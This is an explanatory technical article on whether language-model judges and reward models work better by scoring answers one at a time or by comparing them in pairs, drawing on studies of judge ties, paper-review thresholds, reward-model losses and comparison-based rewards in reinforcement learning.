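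In Landesberg's example, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an average quality of 0.7425, so a judge can improve on it by at most 0.90 - 0.7425 = 0.1575. If the judge gives all four answers the same score, it gains nothing. If it ties the best two at the top, a random choice between them has an average quality of 0.80. The judge then recovers 0.0575/0.1575, or about 37%, of the possible gain, even though it correctly rejected the other two answers.

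On the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. They identified the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Landesberg then had the same model score and compare 7,000 pairs of answers. Five hundred of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier for both methods.

| Measure | Scores | Comparisons |
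|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs in which GPT-5 had given both answers the same score. The reference scores favored one answer in 3,662 of these pairs. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the gap between the reference scores was small and 94.1% when it was large.

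Even when the scores differed, they were right less often than the comparisons, although the comparisons covered nearly all the pairs, including those with tied scores. Pooling can't explain this, because each comparison took one call and each pair of scores took two.

However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the answers together, because the prompts also treated ties differently. The comparison prompt told GPT-5 to choose a winner unless the answers were truly indistinguishable, while the scoring prompt asked for a whole number and didn't discourage giving different answers the same score.

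Having only 20 levels doesn't explain much of the loss either. Landesberg calculated that, if the underlying noise stayed the same, recovery would be 57.6% without rounding, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Twenty levels would therefore be nearly enough if a judge spread its scores over them. The greater problem seems to be that GPT-5 reused the same few scores for answers to the same prompt.

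Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts, using scores only.

| Judge | Released | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
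| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had slightly fewer ties than Claude Sonnet 4 but recovered only half as much, because its scores were less accurate when they weren't tied (66.4% against 77.7%). GPT-5.2, the newest judge in this table, had far fewer ties than the others and recovered the most. Its scores are therefore much less limited than those from the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the large advantage of comparisons may not hold for current models.

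### When comparisons choose worse

Comparisons did worse than scores when Landesberg asked judges to find the best of four answers and strictly counted the cost of each method. Scoring took four calls per prompt, while comparing every pair took six calls and more than twice as many tokens (the chunks of text that developers pay for). A simulation also used only four of the six comparisons, to match the cost of scoring.

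| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from four scores | Recovery from six comparisons | Recovery from four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Four answers make six pairs, so with six calls the judge can compare each pair only once. Position bias then goes uncorrected, because no pair is judged in both orders. Counting wins also discards how much better one answer was than the other.

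These samples are small, and GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% on the 40 prompts, compared with 21.0% on the 5,000. Such a large difference suggests that the 40 prompts or their reference scores were unusual. In another analysis of 3,741 prompts with four answers each, GPT-5's comparisons recovered 51.3%, while its scores recovered 20.7%. But almost none of those prompts had a verdict for all six pairs of answers, so that result is only suggestive too. Landesberg's evidence for comparison is strong when choosing between two answers but mixed when choosing among four.

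People often use judges to choose among several answers from one model, which may be even more alike. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini score four answers by Llama 3.3 70B to each prompt and used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main study, but recovery was only 2.2%.

### Accepting or rejecting papers

An editor who accepts or rejects papers needs scores that fall on the right side of a threshold. Huang and Zhou's *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* tested whether language models give such scores, using papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Huang and Zhou chose 232 papers that covered the whole range of reviewers' scores, from 1 to 10. The main judge was GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from July 2024, which read only titles and abstracts.

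Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o mini either score each paper from 1 to 10 or compare random pairs of papers, with an average of ten comparisons per paper. They turned the comparisons into Elo ratings. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.422 with the reviewers' average scores, and the Elo ratings had one of 0.410. The difference is well within the margin of error, so scoring did not detectably worsen the ordering.

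GPT-4o mini gave 97% of papers a score from 6 to 8, and its scores were on average 2.13 points above the reviewers' scores. One paper proposed a way to map how the topics of a scientific field change over time. All three reviewers gave it a 1, but GPT-4o mini gave it a 7 and described its methodology as apparently sound.

Huang and Zhou counted a paper as weak if its average review was below 6. The judge's scores were below 6 for only 4.3% of the weak papers, compared with 66.4% for the Elo ratings. Accuracy at this threshold was 42.2% for scores and 64.2% for Elo, while rejecting every paper would have been 60.3% accurate.

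Elo had an advantage unrelated to comparison. Its ratings have no natural place on a scale from 1 to 10, so Huang and Zhou stretched them to make the lowest 1 and the highest 10. This spread the ratings out and brought many of them below 6. Huang and Zhou didn't stretch the direct scores.

Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 submissions that had reviewers' scores. GPT-4o mini scored each paper three times, and each paper took part in an average of 25 comparisons. With the threshold at 6, direct scores flagged only 0.5% of weak papers, while Elo flagged 61.4%. To separate how well each method ordered the papers from where it placed them on the scale, they moved each method's threshold so that it rejected about as many papers as the reviewers' scores did. For the direct scores, the new threshold was 7.67.

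| Method | Weak papers flagged, threshold of 6 | Weak papers flagged, matched threshold | Kappa, threshold of 6 | Kappa, matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.5% | 66.9% | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo from comparisons | 61.4% | 62.7% | 0.076 | 0.079 |

Cohen's kappa, like Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. Once the thresholds matched, comparison lost its advantage and scoring did slightly better, with about a quarter as many calls to the judge. Neither method was good enough to use alone, because rejecting every paper was still more accurate than either. To match the thresholds, an editor would also have to estimate the share of weak papers from a sample that people had reviewed.

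Scoring each paper more times improves the ordering but doesn't correct the placement. On the smaller set, Huang and Zhou averaged five scores per paper. This took as many calls as ten comparisons per paper, because each comparison covers two papers. The rank correlation rose to 0.482, above Elo's 0.410, but kappa at the original threshold stayed at 0.046.

Ties made it hard to choose the very best papers. GPT-4o mini used only five different scores on the 232 papers and gave the highest to 87 of them. About 61% of those 87 had an average review score of 6 or more, compared with 40% of all the papers, so the top score was informative. But the scores couldn't identify the best 20 papers, because all 87 were tied.

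Results from the other judges give little reason to expect comparison to fix placement in general. With GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, Elo ratings were slightly more inflated than direct scores and matched the reviewers' order less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.035 compared with 0.194 for direct scores. With Llama 3.3 70B, neither method correlated meaningfully with the reviewers.

### A stronger judge with worse scores

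A better model can produce worse scores if it uses the scale badly. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) had two Google models from 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The judges scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions two at a time, or ranked a whole group. Yu checked their verdicts against the simulation's built-in numerical reward, counting a tie as half right.

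| Judge | Scoring | Comparing two | Ranking a group | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

The stronger judge was 1.4 percentage points better at ranking but 1.8 points worse at scoring. Of the 2,046 descriptions, it gave 274 a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9, so nearly half got one of these two scores. Its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs, which shows that it could distinguish many descriptions it had scored the same.

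Ties again don't seem to explain everything. The stronger judge's scores tied on half the pairs and had an accuracy of 55.3% overall, which means they were right about 61% of the time when they differed. Its rankings were right about 66% of the time on nearly all pairs, including many where the scores tied. But when two landings were almost equally good, every method's accuracy was close to chance.

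The simulation's reward was also an imperfect standard. Some spacecraft standing still on the landing pad didn't receive a bonus because their engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention that condition, so some of their apparent errors were reasonable. This lowers the accuracy of all three methods, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

### Averaging over the score probabilities

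Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Tripathi and colleagues did, can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Suppose a judge's probabilities for answer A are 60% for an 8 and 40% for a 9, while those for answer B are 60% for an 8 and 40% for a 7. The most likely score for both answers is an 8, but their averages differ:

- answer A: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4
- answer B: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6

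Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this repair on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, using judges that scored answers from 1 to 9. The table shows the judges' accuracy when they scored without written reasoning. The last column shows each judge's best result from comparing answers, also averaged over probabilities.

| Judge | Most likely score | Average score | Comparison |
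|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 72.2% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B (May 2024) | 62.7% | 72.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B (May 2024) | 66.0% | 75.2% | 69.7% |

For GPT-4o, averaging closed 4.0 points of the 6.5-percentage-point gap between scoring and comparing, or about 60%. On MT-Bench, it closed about half of the gap. With the three smaller judges, average scores beat comparisons on RewardBench. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge needs to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer.

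Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied for 17% of pairs, and the averages chose the right answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (72 - 50), or about 3.7 percentage points. For Llama, 35% of pairs were tied and the averages chose correctly in 69% of them, which by the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

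A finer scale does not replace averaging. When the researchers replaced the nine-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. A judge that tends to give certain numbers can keep doing so on a longer scale, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's study.

However, averaging can make a fine scale more useful. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined averaging with a fine scale, using Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024. The share of pairs where the model's scores conflicted with its comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%, including cases where one method gave a tie and the other chose a winner.

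Asking the judge to reason before scoring can undo the benefit of averaging, because the judge usually picks one score while reasoning. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote an explanation first, the accuracy of its average scores fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 88.0% to 87.4%. Averaging may help little with judges that always reason before answering.

Developers also can't always get the probabilities. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT provided them for only the five most likely tokens, and Gemini didn't provide them at all at the time. Even when they are available, one score may have almost all the probability. Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned a single score a probability above 99% in 83% of cases, so the average would barely differ from that score. The tiny probabilities of the other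 scores still helped predict people's ratings, but using them required a separate model trained on human ratings.

A developer without access to probabilities can ask for several scores and average them. In a sample of 500 prompts from Landesberg's study, at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. Averaging five scores per answer reduced that to 29%, but the judge's accuracy at finding the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

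### Near-equal answers and varied pools

The studies by Landesberg and by Huang and Zhou seem to disagree partly because their judges had different tasks. Landesberg's judge chose between answers to the same prompt, which were often so similar that a whole-number score couldn't separate them. The 232 papers in Huang and Zhou's study ranged from very weak to excellent, so even five different scores could preserve much of their order. For accepting or rejecting papers, the main problem was that almost every score was too high, and moving the threshold corrected for that.

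Closeness in quality explains only part of comparison's advantage. Quality varied much less across the full set of 11,513 papers than across the 232, and the rank correlations fell to 0.204 for scores and 0.142 for Elo. If comparison always helped with items of similar quality, the Elo correlation should have fallen less than the score correlation. Two answers to one prompt may be easier to compare because they attempt the same thing, so a judge can check one claim or step against another. Two abstracts on unrelated topics have few claims or steps that correspond. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

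A capable judge should compare two similar answers to the same prompt, with checks for position and style. For several candidates, a developer can start with average scores and then compare the leaders, after confirming on a sample that the extra calls improve the choice. A developer who needs to accept or reject varied outputs can use scores, but should set the threshold with outputs people have already judged. Thresholds and other adjustments that preserve the order of the scores can't change which answer ranks first. When Landesberg applied such an adjustment to five judges, their overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

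## Training reward models on pairs, on scores, or on both

Most reward models learn from comparisons but then score answers one at a time. They can do this because, even during training, they score the preferred and rejected answers separately, and only the loss function compares the two scores.

In the influential early paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using people's choices between short video clips. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They also tested both kinds of feedback with a computer providing it instead of people. For the robots, learning to predict comparisons worked much better than learning to predict exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale. For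 the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

### The pairwise loss

Training minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions are bad. For one pair of answers the usual loss is

loss = -log σ(r(chosen) - r(rejected))

Here r is the model's score for an answer, log is the natural logarithm and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z)). The sigmoid is the Bradley-Terry curve, so the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the person's verdict. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this loss as the default for reward models trained on pairs.

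Suppose a person preferred answer A to answer B, but the model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.0. The gap is -0.5, so the model assigns the person's verdict a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. To reduce the loss, training raises A's score and lowers B's by equal amounts, in proportion to the 62% probability the model assigns to the wrong verdict. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.31, to 0.81 for A and 0.69 for B. The probability that A is preferred rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. If A had already led by 3 points, the same step size would have moved each score by only 0.02.

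The two scores still add up to 1.5 after the step, so the update doesn't determine their overall level. Each prompt's scores can therefore end up shifted by an arbitrary constant.

In practice, training adjusts a neural network's weights, not the scores themselves, so each step also changes the scores of similar answers. The method depends on this because, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out, each answer in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, enough to estimate each chatbot's quality separately. A reward model instead has to learn how quality depends on features that many answers share. The paper proves that, with enough comparisons, the differences between the model's scores approach the true differences if the true reward varies smoothly with those features.

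A reward model's score for one answer therefore draws on thousands of judgements about other answers. In that respect, it is more like a score from a full comparative judgement exercise than a mark from one examiner.

The choice of pairs affects what the reward model learns. The same paper simulates labelers who compare two random answers from one language model and make more mistakes when the answers are close in quality. In one case the labelers get 67.5% of pairs right, and quadrupling the variance in quality raises this to 77.8%. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn to recognize refusals or poor formatting without learning to recognize subtle falsehoods.

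### Learning from ratings

With ratings, developers can train the model by regression, which makes its score match the number a person gave:

loss = (r(answer) - rating)²

Suppose the person in the example gave A a 3 and B a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The model's scores, 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, are both too low, so regression raises both. With a step size of 0.1, A moves to 1.0 and B to 1.2. The order is still wrong, but both scores are closer to the ratings, and a second step puts A ahead.

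A reward model trained by regression therefore learns where each answer falls on the scale as well as how the answers rank. It can also learn differences in how harshly raters score, which cancel out when one rater compares two answers.

A model that scores outputs accurately will predict comparisons accurately. If every score is within 0.2 of the truth, the gap between any two scores is within 0.4 of the true gap, and the Bradley-Terry chance of winning is off by at most 10 percentage points. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses such a bound to argue for combining the two methods. Accurate comparisons don't guarantee accurate scores, because a model can predict every comparison correctly with scores that are all far too high.

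### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Comparing the two methods fairly requires both scores and preferences for the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both at Nvidia for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each of two answers to a prompt on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but couldn't call a tie. For most pairs, at least three annotators gave a preference.

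The experiment tests whether a reward model learns more from scores or from preferences. It doesn't test whether people judge better when they see answers together, because the annotators saw both answers before they rated either one.

The preferences closely followed the differences in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. But in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently favored one. The preferences therefore contained some distinctions that the five-point ratings did not record.

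The researchers tried three pairwise losses. The plain loss used only which answer won. The other two also used the strength of the preference, m, which was 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better:

- with a margin: -log σ(gap - m)
- scaled: -m × log σ(gap)

Suppose annotators called A much better than B, and the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B. The plain loss is 0.31. The margin loss is 2.13, because a lead of 1 falls short of the margin of 3. The scaled loss is 0.94, the same as if the pair had appeared in the data three times.

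All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from July 2024. Some were trained directly from it, and others from a version that had first been trained with regression on the helpfulness ratings. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training method | Starting from Llama | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | |
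| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4% | |
| Plain pairwise loss | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Pairwise loss with a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled pairwise loss | 92.7% | 93.7% |

On RewardBench, the best regression model and the best pairwise model were 0.3 percentage points apart, or roughly nine of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of label matters little as long as the training uses all the information in it, including how strong each preference is.

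Training on ratings first and preferences second worked best. The opposite order reached only 92.2%, perhaps because pairwise training had left the scores far outside the 0-to-4 range that regression then had to match.

The researchers also tested whether the pairwise formula alone explained the improvement. For the second stage, they replaced the stated preferences with pairs derived from the ratings. Accuracy was 92.9%, no better than regression alone, so the gain seems to have come from what people added by comparing the answers. The stated preferences also worked better for training a language model directly, without a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, a model trained on them scored 40.4%, compared with 32.6% for one trained on pairs derived from the ratings.

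These differences are small, and luck could explain some of them. For each method, the researchers reported whichever of several saved versions did best on RewardBench itself. When they removed 42 training prompts whose wording overlapped with the benchmark and retrained the best model, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.3%. That change is larger than the gap between regression and the scaled loss.

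A later test on the same data favored ratings more clearly. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained many base models by both methods, and regression beat pairwise training by a large margin. Regression may have done better because win-or-loss labels leave out the strength of each preference. It may also have helped that the preference data omits pairs annotators couldn't separate, while a model trained on ratings can learn that two such answers are equally good. Both explanations fit Whitfill and Slocum's argument that order alone leaves out useful information.

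Scores from the two methods also have different uses. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer below a chosen level. The best pairwise model's scores on RewardBench ran from -33.5 to 2.7. An answer scoring -15 was as likely to be rejected as preferred, so these scores are useful mainly for comparing answers to the same prompt.

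### When the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order and doesn't need to predict how often one answer beats another. If three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 5, a model that scores them 1, 4 and 5 will still pick the best one.

That is enough when a developer generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the best. It may not be enough for choosing between language models that each write a mixture of good and bad answers. Suppose one model always writes the answer worth 2, while another writes the answer worth 1 half the time and the answer worth 5 the other half. The second model is better, because its true average reward is 3 and the first model's is 2. But the distorted scores average 4 for the first model and 3 for the second, so the first looks better.

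Reinforcement learning normally maximizes average reward, so it can make this mistake even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Correct rankings would be enough for reinforcement learning too if training could make a model write the best possible answer to every prompt, without the tradeoffs that Whitfill and Slocum describe.

If only order matters, developers may not need the pairwise loss either. The paper proposes labeling every preferred answer a win and every rejected answer a loss, then training an ordinary classifier on single answers. The classifier's log odds of a win serve as the reward. A good answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a terrible answer, but the effect of such unlucky pairings should partly average out over many pairs.

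The paper compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs, using answers from small language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each reward model chose the best of 500 answers to a prompt, and a separate reward model measured how good the choices were. The classifiers generally chose better answers than the Bradley-Terry models. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the training labels were wrong, but lost more accuracy as errors increased.

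The labels came from a reward model too, with random errors that were more common for close pairs. The paper bases that assumption partly on the experiments with tones and lines. Human errors also include consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, which neither method would correct. The result still shows that comparisons can be a good way to collect labels even if the training formula never compares two answers.

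### Seeing one candidate or two

Some reward models always read two candidate answers together. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to do this with the same preference data. It reached 90.0% on RewardBench when trained only to name the better answer, and 88.1% when also trained to write out people's reasons for preferring it. The models that scored answers separately all did better. But they produced a number, while this one had to write its verdict as text, so reading two answers together may not have caused the difference.

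*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing the model a second candidate more directly, though on pictures of vehicles. The system generates videos of rare driving events, such as a car rolling over, and the researchers needed a reward model to recognize badly drawn vehicles. They trained one version that received two pictures together and another that scored each picture alone. Both used the same pretrained image network, which stayed fixed during training.

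The researchers labeled the pairs without human raters. They generated each video three times, guiding the generator with a rough image of the scene for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. Vehicles looked worse with less guidance, so the researchers treated the picture with more guidance as the better one. They also blurred or distorted the pictures, always damaging the worse one more. On test pairs, the model that took both pictures as input was right 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the model that took one.

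That is almost half as many errors, but the two models differed in another way. The single-picture model could only give scores between 0 and 1, so the largest possible gap was 1. That gap corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, which meant the loss could never fall below 0.31. The model that saw both pictures had no such limit. Training therefore kept penalizing the single-picture model even for clear pairs that it had ordered correctly.

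The task also suited direct comparison because both pictures showed the same vehicle at the same moment, so their details lined up. Two essays rarely line up this way. The labels measured known damage to a picture, not human preference, so the result may not carry over to judgments of writing. Zhang and colleagues also used each reward model to train the video generator, but compared the results only by looking at examples from five scenarios.

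In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for generated and edited images that learns from pairs but always scores one image at a time. The model writes a checklist for the image, answers each item yes or no, and gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained it first on about 48,000 scored examples and then on about 4,000 pairs.

In the second stage, the model evaluates each image in a pair eight times without seeing the other. An evaluation earns a reward if its score falls on the correct side of the other image's average. For example, if the preferred image averages 7.0 and the other averages 6.5, an evaluation that gives the preferred image 6.8 earns the reward, but one that gives it 6.4 doesn't. For generated images, the score must also differ from the other image's average by at least a small margin.

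The researchers first tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry curve, but it kept growing as the gap between the two images' scores widened. Scores drifted toward the ends of the scale, even for pairs the model already ordered correctly. Under the new rule, the reward stops growing once the scores are far enough apart.

The second stage raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2% on the edited images in MMRB2, a benchmark of people's preferences. On its generated images, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.9%, excluding pairs with tied scores. As in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, training on preferences helped after training on scores. But Bai et al. didn't test whether more training on scores would have helped as much.

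Training also made ties much less common. The original model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave tied scores to 56.6% of the pairs of generated images, while the finished reward model tied 20.7%. So scoring one candidate at a time doesn't have to produce the bunched scores that prompted judges often give.

Bai and colleagues scored images separately for two reasons. First, models' verdicts on a pair often changed when the images switched places. On MMRB2's edited images, this happened for 54.7% of pairs with Qwen3.5-9B and 25.5% with the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Second, scoring 24 images separately takes 24 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 276, or 552 if each pair is shown in both orders.

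Any model that compares every pair needs the extra computation. The verdicts that changed when the pictures were swapped are a weaker reason to use a single-image model, because they came from general-purpose models that the researchers hadn't trained to compare images. Zhang and colleagues' model avoids the problem by processing each pair in both orders and using half the difference between the two outputs, so swapping the pictures can't change which one wins. Bai and colleagues didn't train a version that sees two images, so their results show that a single-image model can learn from pairs, but not that it beats a model that sees both.

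A reward model can also read a group of answers at once. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained one that reads a principle, such as favoring clear language without jargon, along with several answers to a prompt. It returns a score for each answer and a ranking. Training penalizes the model more for swapping answers that are far apart in quality. If three answers deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is penalized more than swapping the last two. The model can compare the answers without a separate call for every pair, but an answer's score may depend on which other answers are in the group.

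## Comparisons as the reward in reinforcement learning and as an oversight signal

Even when a judge scores answers separately, reinforcement learning often makes the scores relative. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training rewards each answer for how far it beats the group's average. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, give the calculation as

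advantage = (reward - group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a judge scores four answers to a prompt 8 each. Every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the judge instead compares all six pairs, the answers might win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. The mean number of wins is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.29, so the advantages are 1.16, 0.39, -0.39 and -1.16.

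Subtracting the mean removes whatever shifts all the scores for a prompt equally, including the judge's severity and the prompt's arbitrary constant. Scores of 8, 8, 8 and 9 therefore have the same effect as scores of 2, 2, 2 and 3. Uniform inflation does no harm, but ties do, because tied answers get the same reward even if one is better.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences. In a group of two, the better answer gets an advantage of 0.71 and the worse one -0.71, whether their scores were 100 and 0 or 0.2 and 0. Even if labelers supplied the exact amounts that Whitfill and Slocum ask for, the division would give a lethal error on one prompt no more influence than a clumsy sentence on another. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

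### Equal answers with unequal rewards

Now suppose the four answers are equally good and the judge picks each winner at random. Without ties, the six comparisons produce six wins, which can't be divided equally among four answers, so some answers always come out ahead. In 24 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts, the answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, which gives them exactly the same advantages as if they had really differed in quality.

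Random errors like these slow training but tend to cancel out over many prompts. If the judge instead picks the longer answer whenever it can't find another difference, every group of near-equal answers pushes the model toward writing more.

Separate scores can have a similar problem. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's answers become more alike as it improves, so their scores may all fall between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When the researchers scored one group of answers repeatedly, a single answer's scores varied about as much as the scores of different answers. Dividing by the scores' small standard deviation then magnifies the judge's noise.

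Their remedy is to rank the answers through comparisons and space the rewards evenly, from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. But these rewards cover the full range even when the answers are equally good. The remedy therefore works only if the judge's comparisons are more accurate than its scores.

Another option is to discard verdicts that look unreliable. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) pair up a group's answers at random and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. They leave both answers out of the update if the two verdicts conflict. This rule removes verdicts that depend only on position, but it keeps half the verdicts of a judge that guesses at random. It also does not correct a bias toward longer answers, so Cao and colleagues reduce the reward for long winners.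 A winner twice as long as the shortest winner in its group gets half the reward.

### Ceilings and floors

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained models to search the web and write research reports. At first, the judge scored each report separately, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The total was close to the maximum in about half of cases, so many reports got nearly the same reward. They then had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model and call it a win, a tie or a loss. Nearly every verdict was a loss, so the rewards were again almost all the same.

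A reference is most useful when it is about as good as the answers it is compared with. If each of a model's reports has an independent 5% chance of beating the reference, all eight reports in a group will lose about 66% of the time (0.95^8). If the chance is 50%, all eight will get the same verdict less than 1% of the time.

Xie and colleagues settled on a graded comparison. The judge sees both reports together but gives each its own score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted average turns these into totals between 0 and 1, and then

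score = new report's total / (new report's total + reference's total)

Training converts the score into one of five rewards:

| Score | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | 0 |

If the new report has a total of 0.60 and the reference has 0.70, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.70), or 0.46. The report loses but still earns a reward of 0.5, so the model can learn which of its losing reports came closest. Because the reward changes in steps, small fluctuations in the score don't affect it except near a boundary.

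This method still compares each new report with a second one, but it gives a graded reward instead of only recording which report is better. Xie and colleagues show that the two simpler rewards had stopped being informative. However, they don't compare models fully trained with each of the three rewards, so they don't show how much the graded reward improved the final model. The graded reward will also become less informative once most new reports match the reference, because most rewards will then be 1. The developer will then need a better reference.

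In another unsuccessful attempt, Xie and colleagues chose pairs of reports by their scores and trained the model directly to prefer the higher-scoring one. Training was unstable and the reports didn't improve. They suspect that small gaps in the scores often didn't reflect real differences in quality. If so, training on those pairs treated a doubtful difference as a definite preference.

### Changing only how the judge is asked

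An October 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether comparisons produce a better model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2,560 prompts with eight answers each. Another model had written three to five criteria for each prompt. The judge compared every pair of answers on each criterion, which gave each answer a win rate per criterion. An answer earned a higher reward if its win rates were closer to the best in the group and further from the worst. Criteria counted for more if they were important to the prompt, separated the answers well and didn't duplicate other criteria.

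In one version, the researchers kept this formula but replaced the win rates with scores that the judge gave to each answer separately.

| Benchmark | Trained on comparisons | Trained on separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 85.35 | 72.33 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 41.23 | 36.91 |
| WildBench | 61.83 | 60.40 |
| WritingBench | 63.66 | 61.81 |
| Average | 63.02 | 57.86 |

Comparisons did better on all four benchmarks, but AlpacaEval 2 accounts for nearly two-thirds of the average gain. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both compare a model's answers with a baseline's, which resembles the training task. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged both the training answers and the benchmark answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to write answers that this particular model picks in comparisons, and the researchers didn't check the results with human judges.

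Pooling could also explain part of the gain, because each win rate combines seven verdicts while a separate score is a single judgment. Averaging seven scores per answer would have made the test fairer.

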